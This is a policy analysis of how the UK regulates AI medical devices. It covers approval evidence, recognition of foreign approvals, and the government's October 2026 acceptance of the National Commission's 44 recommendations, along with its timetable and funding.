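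Using interviews and other evidence about the programme, the researchers found that busy staff had little time for the project, old and varied computer systems made the tools hard to install, and some staff were sceptical of AI. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each problem contributed, but faster approval by a device regulator would not have fixed any of these problems. The results support techUK's complaint about NHS procurement more than a general complaint about device law, and the staff's scepticism gives some support to ai@cam.

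Clearer rules seem to speed up approval. Ariel Stern (2017) studied high-risk medical devices in the United States and found that the first product of a new type spent 34% longer in the approval process than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The technology's novelty explained little of the difference, but approval times fell when the regulator published objective guidelines. This is probably the best evidence that companies are right to care about predictability. It also suggests that a regulator can save time by writing down what it expects, without accepting weaker evidence. The study did not examine AI, or whether hospitals bought more devices after the guidelines appeared.

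### Access in Europe and the United States

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) found 222 AI devices approved in the United States and 240 in Europe between 2015 and 2020. Both approved 124 of the same devices, and Europe approved 80 of those first. The FDA's public list of approved AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025. The UK does not appear to have an equivalent list, so the AI devices on sale there are hard to count. Even a good count would not measure access, because 20 products that read the same kind of scan may help patients no more than two would, and none will help if hospitals don't use them.

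Earlier access may also carry safety risks. Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the rate for devices approved first in Europe was 2.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

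That is the strongest evidence for the fear that faster access brings more risk. But almost all such devices were hardware, and the EU has since adopted stricter rules. The study also counted alerts and recalls, not injuries, and did not measure how many patients benefited from getting a device sooner. Still, it shows that a country cannot assume faster access adds no risk.

### Recognising foreign approvals

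The quickest way to remove duplication might be to accept another country's decision. Sidley's *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (2026) reports that Great Britain already does this for most of the medical devices in use there, which carry the EU's CE mark. Lord Winston, a member of the committee, asked Tallon whether the AI tools he had seen radiologists using were unregulated. Tallon replied that they almost certainly had a CE mark. He said most AI devices take this route, and that about three-quarters of them read scans or other images.

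| Where a company first gets approval | How the device can enter Great Britain | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | With its CE mark | Allowed until 2030 at the latest; the MHRA has consulted on making it permanent |
| EU, for a device that British rules place in a higher class | Through a new reliance route | Proposed in the same consultation |
| United States, Canada or Australia | With a Certificate of International Reliance | In the draft regulations |
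| Great Britain | With a certificate from a British approved body | Allowed now |

The third route is now open to more software. Many American devices reach the market through the *510(k)* process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The MHRA's earlier *Statement of policy intent international recognition of medical devices* excluded software approved this way. The government later reversed the exclusion, according to Trust's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach*. The great majority of American AI devices use 510(k), so the route would have helped few of them without the reversal. But in 2011 an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k), because showing that a device resembles an older one does not establish that either is safe and effective.

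How much time Britain would save by recognising American approvals depends on where companies launch first. By 2020, 124 AI devices had been approved in both Europe and the United States. Europe approved 80 of them first, and those could have entered Britain with a CE mark, so accepting American approval would have brought in at most the other 44 sooner. The benefit may be larger now, since the EU's stricter rules have given companies more reason to launch first in the United States.

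Tallon's broader argument for recognition was that companies design products for the largest markets and give low priority to small countries with their own requirements. The MHRA therefore aims to match other regulators unless it has a good reason to differ. The MHRA and the FDA are also placing staff in each other's offices. According to Reed Smith, the two agencies agreed in April 2026 to explore mutual recognition, which could let a British company use its UK approval to enter the American market.

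### The evidence that a foreign approval leaves out

A foreign regulator can establish that software works in the setting where the company tested it, but that may not be enough to show that it works in the NHS. In breast screening in the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and women typically attend every year or two. The NHS invites women every three years, and two people usually read each mammogram. A study showing that software helps an American radiologist working alone would not establish that it can safely replace the second British reader.

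Britain also calls back a smaller share of screened women for more tests, 5% or less compared with roughly 10% in the United States. If a British programme that screened 2 million women a year used software set to the American rate, clinics could call back about 100,000 more women a year, most of whom would not have cancer. The clinics might not have enough staff to see them.

The MHRA (2025) expects its surveillance rules of June 2025 to identify such problems quickly once a device is on sale in Britain. The rules may quickly reveal extra callbacks, but a moderate rise in missed cancers could go unnoticed for months. Tallon said the MHRA would also apply its own checks to American products. The most useful check would probably be a test on past British scans, with separate results for different machines and patient groups. A company might finish this in weeks, without repeating the whole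 foreign assessment, because the scans and eventual diagnoses already exist.

Recognising foreign approvals also means accepting another regulator's view of how much risk is tolerable. Tallon wants Parliament to give the MHRA power to approve devices itself, partly so that it can set the UK's own "risk appetite" for AI. That would have limited effect if most AI devices continued to arrive with a foreign approval. The MHRA has suggested concentrating British assessment on innovative products, including AI, that come to market in the UK first. This would use scarce experts well, provided that the MHRA could still refuse or restrict a recognised product that performed badly on British patients.

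### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Companies, the Commission and those worried about safety all want monitoring after sale, and techUK itself asked the MHRA to set expectations for detecting falling performance and improper use. Nobody defends making a supplier prove the same thing to every trust. Better evidence could settle some of the remaining dispute. The MHRA and NHS England could find out whether device law or NHS purchasing causes more delay by recording, for each AI product, the dates on which its maker applied for approval, received it, signed a first contract and first supplied a hospital that used it with patients. Data could also show whether certification makes hospitals more willing to buy, and whether monitoring catches failures soon enough to justify asking for less evidence before sale.

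Other disagreements would remain even if everybody accepted the same figures. Suppose that releasing a tool a year early would lead to earlier treatment for 100 patients but delay treatment for 20 others by wrongly reassuring them. Someone who counts each patient equally would release it early, but someone who thinks harming a patient is more than five times as bad as failing to help one would wait. The choice becomes harder if most of the 20 belong to a group that the tool serves badly, or if the company gains from early release whatever happens to them. Tallon is right that delay also harms people, but that does not settle how many patients a regulator may let a tool harm in order to help 100 others.

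## The government's response and the timetable

On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations, 26 days after the Commission published its report. Acceptance did not change any law or give companies or hospitals new duties. It is a political promise that ministers or their successors can delay or drop.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), a 42-page policy paper, sets out the first priorities and an initial next step for every recommendation. The government promised to publish a roadmap with the full set of timelines and responsibilities by spring 2027.

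The response has ten priority areas. (The MHRA's announcement gave the number as nine at first, and the agency corrected it the same day.) The announcement does not list the ten, but its commitments cover eight subjects:

- changes to AI devices after approval
- qualification and classification
- staged authorisation
- monitoring of devices in use
- patients' involvement in decisions
- redress after poor care
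- fair access to the benefits of AI
- information for patients about AI in their care

### How firm the commitments are

The government accepted every recommendation, but it promised more action on some than on others. The table lists them from the firmest commitment to the weakest.

| Type of commitment | What the government promised | The least that would fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| Action under way | Phase 3 of AI Airlock, on monitoring devices after sale | Running the programme |
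| Guidance | A draft on managing changes to AI devices, by December 2026 | Publishing a draft, which companies need not follow |
| Consultation | Asking how to qualify and classify AI devices, from 2027 | Asking the question, even if the law stays the same |
| Work with partners | More patient involvement, better access to redress and a fair share of the benefits | Hard to say, because the announcement sets no measure or date |
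| Option to explore | Staged authorisation | Studying the idea, even if the MHRA then rejects it |

The new classification rules are more important than the government's firmest commitment, AI Airlock, because they could affect every company that sells health software in Great Britain. AI Airlock took seven products in its last phase.

The government's wording matters most for staged authorisation, which the Commission wanted the MHRA to introduce. The government promised only to explore "new staged authorisation pathways". Some caution is reasonable while much of the design is undecided, but a company planning to launch a product in 2028 cannot count on the pathway existing by then.

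### The timetable

Some of the relevant dates come from the response, and others belong to separate reforms that the Commission's proposals depend on.

| Date | Event | Part of the response? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | Government accepts the recommendations, and AI Airlock Phase 3 opens for applications | Yes |
| 22 October 2026 | Webinar for AI Airlock applicants | Yes |
| November 2026 | MHRA due to select the first developers for Phase 3 | Yes |
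| 23 November 2026 | MHRA launches a separate sandbox for digital mental health technologies | No |
| By December 2026 | Draft guidance on changes to AI devices due | Yes |
| 14 January 2027 | Law Commission's consultation on product liability closes | No |
| By spring 2027 | Full roadmap for all 44 recommendations due, with regular progress updates afterwards | Yes |
| June 2027 | Draft device regulations, which include change plans, expected to take effect | No |
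| During 2027 | Consultation on qualification and classification begins | Yes |
| Late 2027 | Law Commission's final recommendations expected | No |

The roadmap will probably appear before the classification consultation ends, so it can include dates for deciding on the new rules but not the rules themselves. This also limits the other commitments it can contain. For example, the MHRA cannot say how many companies would have to file more frequent performance reports until it knows which products count as devices and which stay in Class I.

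Past reforms suggest that the law will change slowly after the consultation. The MHRA consulted on reforming device regulation in 2021, and the government published its response in June 2022. The resulting stricter surveillance rules took effect in June 2025, nearly four years after the consultation. If new classification rules took as long, they would take effect in about 2031. The MHRA could move faster because it has already done some of the work on software, but companies would need time to obtain certificates for products that moved out of Class I.

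### Guidance, regulations and Acts

The Commission grouped its recommendations into three chapters: proportionate lifecycle regulation; system-wide responsibility; and trust, transparency and predictability. The first is mostly about device law. Much of the second depends on hospitals and health departments, over which the MHRA has little authority.

| Route | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
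| MHRA guidance | How to manage updates, and how to apply human factors | The MHRA |
| Regulations under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 | A new definition of a medical device, new risk classes and fines that the MHRA imposes itself | Ministers, after consultation and with Parliament's approval |
| A new Act | Powers over health software that is not a device | Parliament |
| NHS contracts, standards and purchasing | AI readiness, duties shared between hospital and supplier, and telling patients about AI | The health department, NHS England and individual trusts |
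| Decisions in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | The same matters in their own health services | The devolved governments |

Guidance is the quickest route because the MHRA can publish it without a vote in Parliament. It can explain how the agency interprets the law but, unlike regulations, it cannot create an offence or remove a duty. Parliament can normally only approve or reject regulations as a whole, so companies and patient groups have their best chance to change the details during the consultation.

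Staged authorisation might need regulations too. The MHRA can already let a manufacturer supply a device without the usual certification if that is necessary to protect health, as it did for ventilators and tests during the Covid-19 pandemic. This power suits emergencies and patients with no alternative. Using it for an X-ray tool that competes with several certified ones would go well beyond those situations, so a permanent pathway would be safer with its own legal basis.

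The NHS route needs no legislation but involves far more people. If the health department published the AI readiness toolbox in 2027, about 200 hospital trusts would have to use it, and thousands of GP practices would need a much shorter version. If the toolbox stayed voluntary, the trusts with the fewest specialists might be the least likely to complete it, although they need it most. The department could instead make completing it a condition of buying AI through national frameworks.

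The roadmap will also have to allow for the reorganisation of the NHS. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department. A task assigned to an NHS England team in the roadmap could therefore pass to another team before it is finished.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The MHRA describes the government's approach to implementation as "coordinated" and "UK-wide". The UK government can promise this for device law in Great Britain, but it does not run the health services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The MHRA issued the October announcement jointly with UK ministers, not with the devolved governments.

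Suppose hospitals in Bristol and Cardiff buy the same X-ray software. The device law is the same in both cities, so the manufacturer must monitor the product in both. But if only the English NHS required hospitals to test the software on their own X-rays before using it, the Cardiff hospital could start using it without that test. The device law would also be different for a hospital in Belfast.

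The devolved governments took part in one of the Commission's working groups, so the proposals will not surprise them. They also have a practical reason to cooperate, because a small health service would save money by using a toolbox that a larger one had already written. The HTN summary of the recommendations assigns the toolbox to "the DHSC and health departments", which could mean one shared version or four. One version with local additions would be easier for manufacturers, who would otherwise answer four sets of questions about the same product.

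### Money and staff

The funding announced alongside the response was £3.6 million over three years for AI Airlock. The announcement gives no budget or staffing figures for the other commitments it describes.

In the invented example of trusts that shared the work of checking AI updates, the 55 specialists would cost roughly £4.4 million a year, at £80,000 each including overheads. That is nearly four times what AI Airlock receives. The sum is small for the NHS, but someone has to budget for it, and it would pay for only one of the tasks the Commission described.

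The MHRA would need more staff as well. Merron (2025), then the minister for patient safety, explained in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* that industry fees pay for most of the agency, but the health department pays for most of its work on devices. To take on staged authorisation and more enforcement, the MHRA would need more money from the department, higher fees from companies, or staff from its other work. Moving staff could slow the supervision of ordinary devices, which also injure people.

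### The Regulatory Horizons Council's earlier report

The government had accepted similar advice before. In November 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advised ministers on regulating new technology, made 15 recommendations on AI as a medical device. The government did not reply until March 2025, when Merron acknowledged that generative AI had emerged in the meantime. She asked officials to talk to the council about a formal review of generative AI in healthcare, and six months later the MHRA launched the Commission.

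The government accepted 15 recommendations (HTN, *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI*, 2025), five of them only "in principle". One of those five was the council's first recommendation, a long-term funding commitment for the MHRA. The government supported "appropriate funding" and pointed to £1 million that an NHS programme had given the agency in October 2023 to pilot a sandbox. It accepted the second recommendation, on strengthening regulators' capacity and skills, without that qualification, but this brought no new money because the MHRA was to expand its AI capacity "within existing resources".

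| What the council recommended | The government's answer in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term funding for the MHRA | Accepted in principle | Three years of funding for AI Airlock |
| Faster access, with more evidence gathered after deployment | Accepted | New surveillance rules in June 2025, and a promise in 2026 to explore staged authorisation |
| Contracts that cover monitoring and a "plan B" if a device is withdrawn | Accepted in principle, as a matter for purchasing | The Commission recommended contracts on risk controls in 2026 |
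| A public register of all AI devices, with their risk class and intended use | Accepted in principle, but "unable to implement it in full at this time" | The Commission recommended a public search for safety information in 2026 |
| Greater use of other regulators' decisions | Accepted | Draft regulations in May 2026 |

The surveillance rules became law, AI Airlock grew from a pilot into a longer programme, and the MHRA drafted rules for recognising foreign approvals. But the surveillance rules and AI Airlock were already under way when the government replied, so they did not result from its acceptance of the recommendations. The recommendations accepted in principle made less progress, and four of the five reappeared in some form in the Commission's report, including local testing of AI and better ways to update it.

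The council's recommendation on the public register stalled. The MHRA already had a public database listing each device's manufacturer and risk class, and the council wanted it to include each AI device's intended use and a summary in plain English. The government had no plans to make companies publish that information, but encouraged them to do it voluntarily. A patient could therefore find out that a product was in Class IIa without learning whether it read X-rays or measured blood pressure.

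In 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations "in full". The difference from its weaker-sounding 2025 response may be partly one of wording. A promise to explore staged authorisation commits the government to little more than accepting it in principle would have done. The council had already recommended the idea behind it, allowing earlier access and gathering more evidence afterwards, and the government had accepted that recommendation.

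There is better reason to expect more this time, because the government replied within a month, set a date for its first guidance and promised a roadmap with named responsibilities. The 2025 reply relied heavily on guidance that the MHRA still had to write, on subjects such as bias and how well products work outside the places where they were tested, and it gave no dates for most of that guidance. Regular progress updates would make delays easier to see, provided that each one listed all 44 recommendations with their original deadlines, rather than only the successes.

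### Reactions to the acceptance

Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) quotes Denniston, the Commission's chair, as "delighted" that the government had listened to the Commission and its contributors. He called AI Airlock's new priorities "an early sign of that shift in practice", which is fair, since they are the only part of the response already in operation.

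Hughes, his deputy, welcomed a commitment to "ensure there are clear routes to redress when things go wrong", as Robinson reports. The government's own wording is a more modest promise to work with partners to "improve access to redress where standards of care fall below expectations", which could mean only a better complaints process.

Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said the government had set out "a clear plan and oversight structure" to deliver the recommendations. There is no roadmap yet, so the plan is less clear than he suggests. The MHRA is responsible for much of the work, so the oversight would be more convincing if someone outside the agency reported on its progress. A parliamentary committee could do this by asking ministers each year which deadlines they had missed.

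The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) was also positive. Matt Westmore, its chief executive, promised to keep working with the MHRA so that the rules for research and for devices remain "clear, proportionate and connected". He did not comment on how the government would pay for the reforms.

Public criticism of the acceptance seems to have been rare. Organisations that wanted the reforms had little reason to complain when ministers agreed to all of them, and the details most likely to cause arguments are still to come. Acceptance does not settle the doubts people raised in September. Ministers need to set out a budget to answer Jennifer Dixon's question about NHS capacity, and they could carry out all 44 recommendations without changing the product liability law that Medical Protection wants reformed.
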